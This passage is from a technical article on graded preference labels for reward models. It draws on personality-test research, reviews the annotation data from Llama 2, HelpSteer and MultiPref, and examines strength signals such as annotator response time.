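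Comparing differences is difficult in practice because it takes a lot of reading. Each judgment involves four responses, and a set of 1,000 pairs allows 499,500 possible comparisons. An efficient sorting method would need about 8,500 judgments to put the 1,000 differences in order, assuming no mistakes.

### Do people measure more precisely with grades?

Most recent experiments on graded comparison come from personality testing. In a traditional questionnaire, people rate how well statements such as "I am the life of the party" describe them. Job applicants can exaggerate, and some people agree with almost everything, so psychologists also use forced choice, in which respondents pick which of two statements describes them better. In graded comparison, respondents also indicate how much better, to try to recover the precision that forced choice loses.

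Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2018), in *Ordinal Factor Analysis of Graded-Preference Questionnaire Data*, had 595 psychology students in Barcelona compare 60 pairs of statements, choosing from five levels that ran from "much more" for one statement to "much more" for the other. The students then rated the same 60 statements one at a time on a five-point scale. The table shows reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than measurement error. For the last column, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares merged the five comparison levels into two.

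| Trait | Ratings | Graded pairs | Graded pairs merged into two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 0.918 | 0.855 | 0.780 |
| Extraversion | 0.928 | 0.880 | 0.811 |
| Openness | 0.883 | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Agreeableness | 0.902 | 0.829 | 0.731 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.902 | 0.832 | 0.755 |

By the standard formula for lengthening a test, a questionnaire with the merged answers would need 1.6 to 1.8 times as many pairs to match the graded one. That is a substantial gain, but it doesn't show how the students would have answered with only two options. Merging always loses information, and here it counted every "about the same" as a choice of the second statement in the pair. Answers originally given as binary choices might have been more informative than the merged ones, or the students might have chosen more carefully without the extra task of grading.

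Ratings did slightly better than graded pairs. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares say this is because each rating measured one trait while each pair mixed two. Scores from the two formats correlated almost perfectly after correction for measurement error, except for agreeableness, where the correlation was 0.94. Both formats therefore seem to measure the same traits.

*Moving beyond Likert and Traditional Forced-Choice Scales* (2024), a larger study by the psychologist Bo Zhang and two colleagues, did include binary answers. It compared forced choice with two, four and five levels against ratings with the same numbers of levels. Ciciora (2023), in *New research points to better way to assess noncognitive abilities*, describes the data as "two samples of more than 4,000 respondents", which could mean the total or the size of each sample. Forced choice was less reliable than ratings with two levels,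 but similarly reliable with four or five. Respondents found forced choice more demanding than ratings, but according to Ciciora they found the graded version easier than the binary one. If that also holds for annotators, the extra buttons needed for grading may distract them less than expected.

Other studies also found that more levels tend to help. Lingel, Bürkner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Personality When Stakes Are High*, found higher reliability with more levels across 960 simulated conditions, though some ways of pairing the statements gave poor results. In *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026), an analysis of 889 datasets, each additional level was associated with about 12% less unreliability. This is only a correlation between different tests, and it covers questionnaires in general.

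There is also evidence that binary forced choice needn't lose much. *Though Forced, Still Valid* found similar reliabilities for forced choice and single statements when each was scored with a suitable model. High reliability can also come from asking more questions. In Schulte, Kaup and colleagues' *The Fakeability of Personality Measurement with Graded Paired Comparisons* (2024), paired comparisons with nine response levels were slightly more reliable than seven-level ratings, but respondents answered 119 pairs and only 42 ratings.

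### Same preferences, different grades

Graded answers reflect a person's habits as well as their preferences. People with an extreme response style favor the ends of a scale whatever the question, and those with a middle response style favor the center. Suppose two annotators, Mara and Tom, perceive the same differences between responses. Mara answers "about the same" for gaps below 0.2 and "much better" for gaps above 2. Tom's thresholds are 1 and 5.

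| Pair | Gap that both perceive | Mara's grade | Tom's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin warning or none | 8 | Much better | Much better |
| Genuine or invented citation | 3 | Much better | Slightly better |
| Correct spelling or typo | 0.5 | Slightly better | About the same |
| The two Canberra answers | 0 | About the same | About the same |

Mara's grades suggest that an invented citation is as serious as a missing warfarin warning, and Tom's suggest that typos don't matter. Converting the grades to numbers and dividing by each annotator's standard deviation wouldn't make them agree, because Mara gives one grade to two pairs that Tom grades differently. Estimating separate thresholds for each annotator could work, but only if both label a similar mix of prompts.

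Response styles rarely reverse the winner in a graded comparison, so relying on the winner alone is safer than treating every number as a measurement. It is uncertain how much they distort the reported strengths. Schulte and colleagues suggest that extreme responding has a negligible effect on graded pairs. *Moving beyond Likert and Traditional Forced-Choice Scales* found that extreme responding was moderate with four response levels, and that extreme and middle responding were both weak with five. With either number of levels, forced choice was less susceptible to response styles than ratings were.

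The results for five levels favor including a "no difference" option, which Zhang recommends. For ordinary ratings, however, *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* reports that scales without a midpoint reduce response styles. The advice may differ because the middle of a rating scale is often a vague "neither agree nor disagree", while the middle of a comparison has a clear meaning. Zhang also says that respondents in Asian cultures choose extreme options less often than Western respondents do, so a developer who hires annotators in several countries could mistake a cultural habit for a difference in preference.

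### From measuring people to scoring texts

Personality tests measure the people who answer them, whereas annotation uses people's answers to measure texts, so different things count as error. If one respondent consistently gives stronger answers than another, a personality test may need to record that as a real difference between them, but a reward model shared by all users treats it as noise. The reliability figures therefore don't tell us how accurately graded labels would score responses.

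Some problems with forced choice in personality tests don't arise when annotators compare texts. Bäckström and Björklund (2023), in *Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality*, point out that comparing one trait with another shouldn't, in theory, reveal the absolute level of either. Psychologists need that level to compare job applicants and have built elaborate models to recover it. A reward model needs only the differences between responses to the same prompt. Faking is also less of a concern, since annotators aren't describing themselves.

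Other problems are worse in preference datasets than in questionnaires. A questionnaire puts the same few dozen pairs to hundreds of people, so researchers can estimate how people respond to each pair. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), which gives personality questionnaires to language models, fits separate thresholds for each of its 30 pairs. A preference dataset usually has one label per pair, so researchers can't fit thresholds for each one. Its pairs also cover a much wider range, from spelling mistakes to dangerous medical advice, and "slightly better" may not mean the same thing for all of them.

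The ribbon and bottled-water experiments are closer to annotation because they score objects, but judging a brand of water takes much less reading and knowledge than judging an explanation of a database failure. A better test for texts would collect grades and binary labels from one group, in equal numbers or over equal hours of work, and compare how accurately each predicts another group's choices on new responses.

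## What do alignment datasets with graded labels show?

Several developers have asked annotators to compare chatbot responses and grade how strongly they prefer the better one. Their data show how people use these grades on a realistic mix of prompts, and whether a strong preference predicts anything about the pair of responses. The developers also filtered the labels heavily, which accounts for some of the most impressive figures.

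### What the early projects collected

OpenAI's summarization project left its annotators' nine-point confidence ratings out of the training loss, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes how the researchers used them elsewhere. They estimated a confidence threshold for each annotator, above which that person's choices should match the researchers' own 80% of the time. They then chose between reward models by testing them only on comparisons rated above the annotator's threshold. Separate thresholds allow for people who use a scale differently, as Mara and Tom do.

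The researchers also tried removing the less confident labels from the training data, which made the reward model worse. Those labels improved the model less than confident ones did, but an unsure annotator's choice evidently still contained some information about which summary was better. Removing labels from the annotators who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either.

Annotators' rate of agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. These figures exclude comparisons on which the annotator or the researcher was indifferent, which include some of the closest calls. A vote among three annotators matched the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single annotator. The project still collected only one label for most comparisons, to cover more of them.

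Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained a model to answer questions by searching the web, and collected about 21,500 comparisons of its answers. Annotators could record various details, but training used only whether one answer was better, worse or equally good. A tie counted as half a win for each answer:

loss for a tie = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d).

This loss is lowest at d = 0, so training on a tied pair moves its two scores closer together. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) reused the WebGPT data in binary form in *LLAMA 2* and listed only 13,333 comparisons. Discarded ties could explain part of the drop.

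Anthropic's 2022 project reduced its strength ratings to a record of which response was preferred, so WebGPT was the only one of these three early projects to use any of the extra detail in training.

### Strong preferences are easier to predict

Meta described the preference data for Llama 2, a family of language models it released in 2023, in unusual detail. Annotators wrote a prompt, picked the better of two responses, and said whether it was "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The last option combines near-equality with uncertainty, so an honest annotator would choose it both for the Canberra pair, where the answers are equally good, and for the database pair, where the annotator can't tell which is better.

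Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The table shows how often each model gave the higher score to the response the annotator preferred in held-out comparisons.

| Annotator's grade | Safety model on safety comparisons | Helpfulness model on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
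| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
| All grades | 64.5% | 63.2% |

Little of this pattern seems to come from Meta's use of the grades in training, since a helpfulness model trained only on which response won showed almost the same decline, from 79.1% to 54.5%. The grades therefore contain information about the responses.

Accuracy near 50% on the weakest grade is harder to interpret. The annotators' choices may have been close to random, so that even a perfect reward model would score about 50%. Or the annotators may have seen small but real differences that the reward model missed. Touvron and colleagues report that annotators also agreed with one another more often on clearly different responses, which suggests that random choices explain at least part of the result.

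The accuracies also let us estimate how far apart the grades are. If we treat each accuracy as a Bradley-Terry win rate, the safety grades correspond to reward differences of 0.21, 0.65, 1.17 and 2.81, from weakest to strongest, and the helpfulness grades to 0.19, 0.44, 0.73 and 1.43. In both cases the step up to "significantly better" is more than twice as large as any other step, so numbering the grades 0, 1, 2 and 3 would understate the strongest one. These estimates are rough because the accuracies reflect the reward model's mistakes as well as the annotators' consistency.

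The 94.3% figure needs a closer look. Safety annotators also recorded whether each response was safe, which divides the comparisons into three groups:

| Type of pair | Share of safety data | Safety model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response safe, rejected response unsafe | 18% | 94.3% |
| Both safe | 47% | 56.9% |
| Both unsafe | 35% | 59.9% |

The accuracy in the first row is the same as on "significantly better" pairs, so annotators probably used that grade mainly when one response was safe and the other wasn't. Meta had also removed every pair in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, on the grounds that people should prefer the safe one. A good safety model would contradict those labels, so removing them raises its measured accuracy. When both responses were safe or both were unsafe, the model did only a little better than chance.

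Over the 14 batches, the share of "negligibly better / unsure" answers rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" answers fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot improving, which meant annotators more often had to choose between two good responses. That is plausible, but Meta also hired more annotators and asked for more complex prompts over the same period, and either change could have made annotators less sure.

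Weak preferences were common. The safety model's overall accuracy of 64.5% is possible only if at least 56% of the test comparisons had one of the two weakest grades. A binary dataset would record those choices in the same way as the ones the model predicted correctly 94.3% of the time.

### Six grades and no tie

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller NVIDIA dataset in which several people judged each pair. Annotators first rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then compared the two responses, choosing "slightly better", "better" or "much better" in either direction, and explained their choice in writing. NVIDIA scored the comparisons from −3 to 3, with no 0. Annotators could reject both responses as invalid but couldn't declare a tie, because NVIDIA wanted them to look for small differences and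 not avoid choosing. Some still wrote in their explanations that the responses were equal.

The guidelines define each grade by the type of difference between the responses:

- **Slightly better** is for minor differences or matters of taste. Both responses should be equally correct and follow the instructions equally well.
- **Better** is for a clear difference, typically when the worse response is still appropriate.
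- **Much better** applies when, for example, one response is correct and the other isn't.

Shared definitions should make annotators like Mara and Tom more consistent, but they also make the grade a poor measure of how much a difference matters. For example, a response that gives the wrong year for a film and one that recommends a dangerous combination of drugs could both lose by the maximum amount.

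Annotators who saw no other difference had to choose the shorter response. They could use their own judgment only if the lengths were equal, as with the Canberra answers, which have 36 characters each. Because the rule moves all undecided annotators toward the shorter response, their choices don't cancel out as random choices would, and a reward model could learn to favor shorter answers.

NVIDIA averaged three of the answers for each pair and rounded the result to a whole number to get an overall grade. This grade was 0 for 22% of pairs and "slightly better" for 33%. The reported standard deviation implies that about 28% were "better" and 17% "much better".

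Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators favored whichever response they read last. Most of the imbalance comes from slight preferences, which favored the second response by 18.5% to 14.8%. Stronger preferences favored it by only 23.1% to 21.7%. We would expect this pattern if reading order mainly affected close comparisons.

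### How filtering raises agreement

Three to five people judged most pairs. Wang and colleagues measured their agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between two annotators' grades) / (average squared gap expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 if annotators always give the same grade and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. Squaring the gaps makes a disagreement between −3 and 3 count nine times as much as one between −1 and 1.

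NVIDIA's raw annotations had a kappa of 0.489, which Wang and colleagues call moderate. In OpenAI's summarization project, annotators agreed with each other on the better summary 72% of the time, equivalent to an unweighted kappa of about 0.44. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but they provide no evidence that NVIDIA's annotators agreed much more than OpenAI's.

NVIDIA then filtered the data in three steps:

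1. For each pair, keep only the three grades that are closest together.
2. Remove the pair if those three grades still span more than two points. This removed 10% of pairs and, together with the first step, raised kappa to 0.843.
3. Remove the pair if the average of the three grades rounds to 0. This removed 22% of the remaining pairs and raised kappa to 0.878.

About 70% of the original pairs (7,118) remained. Wang and colleagues conclude that removing outliers effectively improves agreement. But these steps would raise kappa whatever the quality of the annotations, because they delete disagreements.

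Suppose five people compare two responses and give the grades 3, 3, 3, −3 and −3. Three think the second response is much better, and two think the first is. The first step keeps only the three 3s, so the pair enters the dataset as a case of perfect agreement. The second step can never remove a pair with five grades, because at least three of the five people must prefer the same response, and grades in the same direction are never more than two points apart.

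The third step removes all remaining disagreement about the winner. If three grades span no more than two points but favor different responses, they must be a mix of 1s and −1s, so their average rounds to 0. The grades used for each pair in the training data therefore all favor the same response, however many people originally disagreed, and can differ only in how strongly they favor it.

To see how high these steps can push kappa, suppose that three annotators ignore the responses and pick one of the six grades at random. Their answers can combine in 216 ways, of which 60 pass the second step, with a kappa of 0.83. After the third step, 54 combinations remain. All three grades now lie on the same side, and the average squared gap between two of them is 4/3, compared with 28/3 expected by chance. Kappa is

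1 − (4/3) / (28/3) ≈ 0.86.

Random guessing thus nearly reproduces the published 0.843 and 0.878. (If we count "slightly better" in one direction as only one step from "slightly better" in the other, guessing gives 0.76 and 0.77.)

NVIDIA's annotators weren't guessing, since the raw kappa was well above 0. The filters would also discard 75% of randomly labeled pairs with three annotators each, but they discarded only about 30% of NVIDIA's pairs. Part of that difference may come from pairs with four or five annotators, which pass the filters more easily.

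The raw kappa is a fairer measure of the data's quality. Averaging several people's annotations makes the labels much more reliable, even without discarding any answers. If one annotation has a reliability of 0.489, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.74 for the average of three annotations and 0.83 for the average of five.

NVIDIA excluded the pairs that averaged 0 because it regarded them as low-confidence labels that might add noise. That may be sensible for training, but OpenAI's experience suggests that a two-to-one vote still contains some useful information. The exclusion also leaves the reward model with no examples of close calls on which people disagreed.

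### Preferences between equally rated responses

The same annotators rated the responses and compared them, so we can check whether comparing responses reveals differences that separate ratings miss. The overall preference grade had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. Ratings differed by one point in 58.0% of pairs with a slight preference, and by three or four points in 93.4% of pairs with a strong preference. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because annotators rated both responses just before comparing them and probably tried to be consistent.

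In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still showed a consistent preference. Wang and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that comparisons distinguish responses more finely than ratings do. The hypothesis is reasonable, since two responses can both deserve a 3 without being equally good, but the filters could have produced much of the 45.5%.

Suppose the responses really are equally good, and each annotator tosses a coin between the two "slightly better" options. The chance that NVIDIA's procedure finds a consistent preference depends on how many people judged the pair:

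| Annotators | Needed for a "consistent" preference | Probability from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | All three agree | 25% |
| 4 | At least three agree | 62.5% |
| 5 | At least three agree | 100% |

With a mixture of three, four and five annotators, coin tosses alone could yield 45.5%. The instruction to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal responses would raise the figure further. A better test would use all the original annotations to check whether people agreed on equally rated pairs more often than they would by chance.

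### Same grades, different patterns

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 pairs, labeled with the same six grades. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, work experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge multilingual responses.

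The prompts came from ShareGPT and WildChat, two collections of real conversations with chatbots. Two companies, Scale AI and Translated, supplied the annotators. The kappas in this table were calculated after the second filtering step, so they include pairs that averaged 0.

| Data | Pairs | Prompts | Company | Most common overall grades | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | ShareGPT | Scale AI | Near 0 | 0.843 |
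| HelpSteer3, general | 18,638 | WildChat | Scale AI | Near −2 and 2 | 0.896 |
| HelpSteer3, science | 4,918 | WildChat | Scale AI | Near −2 and 2 | 0.894 |
| HelpSteer3, code | 8,857 | ShareGPT | Scale AI | Near −2 and 2 | 0.897 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 8,063 | ShareGPT | Translated | Near 0 | 0.857 |

Kappa for the whole of HelpSteer3-Preference is 0.890. Wang and colleagues compare this with 0.878 for the earlier dataset, but the earlier figure excludes pairs that averaged 0. With those pairs included, it is 0.843, so the improvement is larger than their comparison suggests. They credit strict recruitment and quality control as well as the filtering. Without a kappa for the raw annotations, we can't tell how much each contributed.

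Kappa also depends on how widely the grades vary. If most pairs receive strong grades in one direction or the other, two unrelated grades will usually be far apart, so the same amount of disagreement between annotators lowers kappa less. This seems to explain why kappa is lower for the multilingual data than for the general data, since the published standard deviations imply an average squared gap between two annotators of about 0.9 in both.

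It is less clear why some groups gave mostly strong grades and others mostly weak ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgments, or that ShareGPT prompts may be easier, which would leave smaller differences between the responses. Neither explanation is enough by itself, because Scale AI also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, where the grades cluster near 0, and the code prompts received strong grades even though they also came from ShareGPT. However, Scale AI may have changed its training between the two projects, and the responses came from different models.

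If Translated's annotators were more cautious, a reward model trained on the grades could learn that multilingual responses differ less than they do. A developer could test for this caution by giving both companies' annotators the same pairs.

The grades also reflect what each group of annotators had to look for. Code annotators considered comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their labels picked the correct program 54.8% of the time on the coding part of JudgeBench, where guessing would score 50%. Wang and colleagues suggest the emphasis on style may be why. Code graded "much better" in this dataset may be much easier to read but no more likely to work.

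The public release of HelpSteer3-Preference includes the pairs whose ratings averaged 0, which NVIDIA left out of the training data for its reward models. Researchers could use these pairs to study close calls, but a 0 means that annotators disagreed about which response was slightly better, not that they were indifferent. NVIDIA removed any pair for which even one annotator said that neither response was valid.

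Annotators also had to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the warfarin pair would never have received a grade, though the typo pair could have. The rule leaves the dataset with many small differences and few cases in which a bad answer could seriously harm someone.

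## Does "slightly better" mean a weak preference or an unsure annotator?

An annotator may answer "slightly better" for both the typo pair and the database pair. The typo judgment is certain but the difference is trivial. The database judgment is close to a guess, and the difference may be huge.

Suppose the annotator is sure that the correctly spelled paragraph is better by 2 points. For the database pair, the annotator sees a 60% chance that A is better by 10 points and a 40% chance that it is worse by 10. The expected difference is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so the annotator could honestly give both pairs the same grade. If the developer has only this annotator's opinion to act on, the shared grade does little harm, because the expected benefit of choosing the preferred response is the same. It does more harm if the developer could still ask an expert, who would change the database judgment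 to +10 or −10 but leave the typo judgment alone. With Meta's label "negligibly better / unsure", the developer can't tell which pairs to send to the expert.

Averaging causes a similar problem when several people judge one pair. If three annotators answer +3, −3 and 0, their average is 0, the same as for three annotators who all answer 0. But two people in the first group have strong and opposite views, while everyone in the second would be happy with either response. A developer who keeps the individual grades can tell the groups apart, because the standard deviation is 3 in the first and 0 in the second.

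The spread still doesn't show whether the first group disagrees about taste or whether somebody made a mistake. Further questions could help:

| Pair | First grade | Same annotator, a week later | Other annotators | After an expert explains both responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | Slightly better | Same choice | Same choice | No change |
| Database | Slightly better | May switch | May split | Much better, in one direction or the other |
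| Political joke | Much better | Same choice | Split | No change |

These patterns are expectations, not experimental results, and they have exceptions. For example, an annotator who knows nothing about databases but always picks the tidier answer to a database question will make the same choice every time.

### Do people repeat their own judgments?

If the same person judges a pair twice, differences in taste between people can't explain a change in their answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small experiment that did this. Participants compared pairs of answers to queries they had previously sent to ChatGPT. One answer in each pair used stored information about the participant and the other didn't, and the researchers selected pairs whose answers differed substantially. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

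| First answer | Same response preferred after three days | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% | 41–74% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% | 60–84% |

The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −6 to +36, so the data are compatible with no difference. The intervals come from Wilson's formula for proportions, which treats the judgments as independent. Only ten people made the judgments, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

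The counting rule also makes slight preferences look less repeatable. Participants could answer "about the same", and a switch to that answer counted as a failure to repeat. A small change of mind is enough to move someone there from "slightly better", but moving from "much better" takes a larger one.

If each "slightly better" answer was either completely firm or a coin toss, a repeat rate of 59% would mean that about one in six was firm. The interval is consistent with anything from none to almost half. The share would be higher if some of the coin tosses landed on "about the same". Participants failed to repeat 12 of the 46 "much better" answers, so those weren't all firm either.

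The researchers responded by training and testing their reward model on only the 291 "much better" pairs, out of the 673 where participants had named a winner. That makes the test cleaner, but a similar step made the reward model worse in OpenAI's summarization project.

The resulting model predicted 72.8% of the choices, close to the 74% rate at which people repeated their own, but a better model could score higher than 74%. If people pick their usual favorite 85% of the time, two of their judgments match with probability 0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 74%, while a model that always predicted the favorite would be right 85% of the time.

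### Do strong preferences take less time?

The time an annotator takes to choose is another possible clue to preference strength, and recording it requires no extra question. Psychologists often explain the link with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person deciding between A and B keeps a running total of evidence that starts at 0. The total drifts towards the better option at a rate v, the difference in value between the two, while random noise moves it up and down. The person picks A when the total reaches a barrier at a, or B when it reaches −a. A more cautious person has barriers further from 0.

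Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the standard results:

P(A chosen) = σ(2av)

average decision time = (a/v) tanh(av),

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. When v = 0, the average time is a². If we ignore the times, the model is just Bradley-Terry with d = 2av.

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, because the drift carries the total straight to a barrier. When the options are equally good, only noise moves the total, so it usually takes longer to reach a barrier. The last column of this table shows how many untimed binary labels provide as much Fisher information about v as one timed label, if we know a and can measure pure decision time.

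| Reward difference d | Chance that A wins | Average decision time relative to an even pair | Binary labels equal to one timed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.60 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.39 | 15 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 190 |

The average decision time falls by more than a third as d rises from 5 to 8. Decision times therefore help most on lopsided pairs and add nothing on even ones. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations based on three existing datasets of human choices, where methods that used decision times identified a person's favorite option more reliably than methods that used only choices.

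To estimate v/a, they code A as +1 and B as −1, then divide the average choice by the average decision time. This requires repeated judgments of each pair, but preference datasets usually have only one. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, instead train a second model to predict the average time for each pair. They designed their loss so that small errors in those predictions have almost no effect on the learned rewards. They tested this on synthetic data and images. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, extend the approach to other models of how people decide.

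Response times could also help when tastes differ. In the earlier example, A was better on average but lost most comparisons, because a minority strongly preferred it and the majority mildly preferred B. Under the drift-diffusion model, the minority would decide in less than half the time, which would reveal how much more they cared. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that choices and times together can recover the average preference even if each person makes only one choice. The proof assumes that everyone has the same barrier.

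They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and $10 later. With 5,000 choices, the estimated trade-off between money and delay was about 4 degrees off the target direction, compared with 6 or 7 degrees for Bradley-Terry. Both methods were already close to the target, and choosing between two amounts of money involves almost no reading.

### Reading time and annotator speed

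The time recorded for an annotator's choice usually includes reading both responses. Suppose that reading takes 150 seconds, give or take 30, and that deciding takes 5 seconds when one response is clearly better and 12 when they are close. The 7-second difference would be very hard to detect amid the variation in reading time. Longer responses also take longer to read, so preferences between them would look weaker. Sawarni and colleagues note that the time people need before they start deciding may depend on the text.

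Annotators also differ in speed and caution. If v = 1, a person with a = 1 takes 0.76 units of time on average and picks the better option 88% of the time. A person with a = 2 takes 1.93 units and picks it 98% of the time. The slower person's preference is equally strong, but their choices are more reliable. A very fast answer may come from someone who didn't read the responses.

Even a perfect measurement of decision time may reflect how easy a difference is to see rather than how strong the preference is. An annotator could spot the misspelling "recieve" immediately but take a minute to notice that a long answer about warfarin never mentions bleeding. Treating faster judgments as stronger preferences would then give the typo more weight than the missing warning.

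### Ranking comparisons by strength

*ResponseRank* proposes a training method for signals like these, which may be informative within a group of comparisons but misleading across groups. It uses only their order, so nobody has to specify how many seconds correspond to how much preference strength. The method has five steps:

1. Group comparisons for which the signal should have the same meaning, such as all those by one annotator.
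2. Write each comparison with the preferred response first, so that its reward difference d should be positive.
3. Sort the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest, for example from the fastest answer to the slowest.
4. Add an artificial entry with a fixed score of 0, called the anchor, at the bottom of each ranking.
5. Train the reward model to make these rankings as probable as possible.

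The probability comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which builds a ranking from the top down. At each stage, the chance of picking an entry is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. The score of a comparison is its reward difference. With two comparisons and the anchor, the probability of the ranking is

P = [e^d₁ / (e^d₁ + e^d₂ + 1)] × [e^d₂ / (e^d₂ + 1)].

Each 1 comes from the anchor, since e⁰ = 1. If the comparison ranked first has a d of 2 and the second has a d of 0.5, the probability is 0.46. If the two values are swapped, the probability falls to 0.14. Training therefore pushes the first difference above the second. Without the anchor, the differences could be in the right order but all negative, meaning that the reward model scored every losing response higher than the winning one.

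When a group contains only one comparison, the formula becomes e^d / (e^d + 1), which is σ(d). The loss is then −log σ(d), as in ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Developers can therefore mix comparisons that have a strength signal with comparisons that don't.

The researchers first tested the method on simulated drift-diffusion choices, with a different random speed for each group. With 50 training comparisons, the method was 77.7% accurate, compared with 76.3% for Bradley-Terry. Its accuracy was only 69.9% when they ranked all the comparisons together, because differences in speed looked like differences in preference strength.

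### Testing the method on MultiPref

MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 pairs of chatbot responses. Two annotators with a relevant graduate degree and two other crowdworkers judged each pair, marked any preference as slight or clear, and gave reasons. The dataset also records how long they took. For training, *ResponseRank* drew one of the four choices at random for each pair, to imitate an ordinary preference dataset. It then ordered the comparisons by different signals and scored the resulting reward models on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark.

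| Signal used to order the comparisons | RewardBench 2 score | Change from Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 | |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 | +3.0 |
| Stated strength, slight or clear | 53.2 | +0.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 | −4.9 |
| Response time | 47.2 | −5.4 |

The scores are averages over 30 training runs. The gain from stated strength could easily be chance (p = 0.414). The result is weak partly because two grades allow very little ranking. Each "clear" comparison needs a "slight" one from the same annotator, and a third of the comparisons could not be paired.

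Ordering by response time did no better than a random order. Response time correlated at 0.47 with the length of the responses but only −0.08 with agreement among annotators. Comparing only responses of similar length weakened the correlation with agreement to −0.05. The recorded times also included answering other questions and writing justifications, so they are a poor measure of how long people take to make a simple choice.

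On held-out MultiPref pairs, even a random order scored higher than Bradley-Terry, 72.2% to 70.9%. Stated strength scored 73.9%, but ordinary Bradley-Terry training scored 74.2% when it stopped after two passes through the data instead of three. A higher score on this test therefore isn't good evidence that a reward model has learned preference strength.

### What does agreement measure?

The agreement signal also includes the annotators' grades. A clear preference counts as 1 and a slight one as 0.5. The score is the total for the more popular response, minus the total for the other, divided by four. Very different sets of answers can produce the same score:

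| Answers from four annotators | Agreement score |
|---|---|
| All four slightly prefer A | 0.5 |
| Three clearly prefer A and one clearly prefers B | 0.5 |
| Two clearly prefer A and two see no difference | 0.5 |

In the first group, everyone shares a weak preference. In the second, people have strong preferences that conflict, and in the third, half the people don't care. So agreement combines preference strength with differences in taste and knowledge. The 3-point gain shows that the combined score helps a reward model, but not whether the gain comes from strength or consensus.

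The comparison with Bradley-Terry is also uneven, because the agreement score uses four people's answers and the baseline uses one. To check whether the extra answers alone explain the gain, the researchers converted agreement into a target probability for the Bradley-Terry loss. This raised the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.5 points (p = 0.314), so ranking the comparisons seems to have made better use of the same information. However, they used RewardBench 2 scores to choose the training settings, which were the same for all methods.

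With agreement scores, the method matched Bradley-Terry using about 30% fewer pairs. This doesn't reduce annotation work if a developer has to collect the scores from scratch. Seventy pairs with four annotators each require 280 judgments, while 100 ordinary pairs require 100. The method makes more sense for a dataset that already has several judgments per pair. The scores also have to be fairly reliable, since performance fell below Bradley-Terry when the researchers shuffled half of them.

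### Recording magnitude and confidence separately

*SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recorded strength and confidence as separate numbers. Three language models (Qwen-Max, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) labeled 59,960 pairs from UltraFeedback. For each pair, a model named the main type of difference, such as safety or style. It also gave separate scores from 0 to 1 for the size of the difference and for its confidence that the difference was real and that the dataset had picked the right winner. The models were instructed to judge the two independently.

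The method then multiplies the scores together to set a separate β for each pair in DPO:

β = 0.03 + 0.27 × magnitude × confidence.

A certain but trivial difference, with a magnitude of 0.2 and a confidence of 1, gets a β of 0.084. A large but doubtful difference, with a magnitude of 1 and a confidence of 0.2, gets the same β. Training therefore treats the typo and database pairs alike, even though their labels differ.

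A larger β gives a pair more weight only at first. In DPO, d is β times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. At the start of training, a pair with β = 0.3 has ten times the gradient of one with β = 0.03, but its d grows faster, so its gradient shrinks sooner. Once the log-ratio difference passes about 10, the pair with the smaller β has the larger gradient. Long training could therefore undo some of the intended emphasis on large, certain differences.

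He and colleagues compared their method with ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the responses and the scores are adjusted for length. The table shows win rates.

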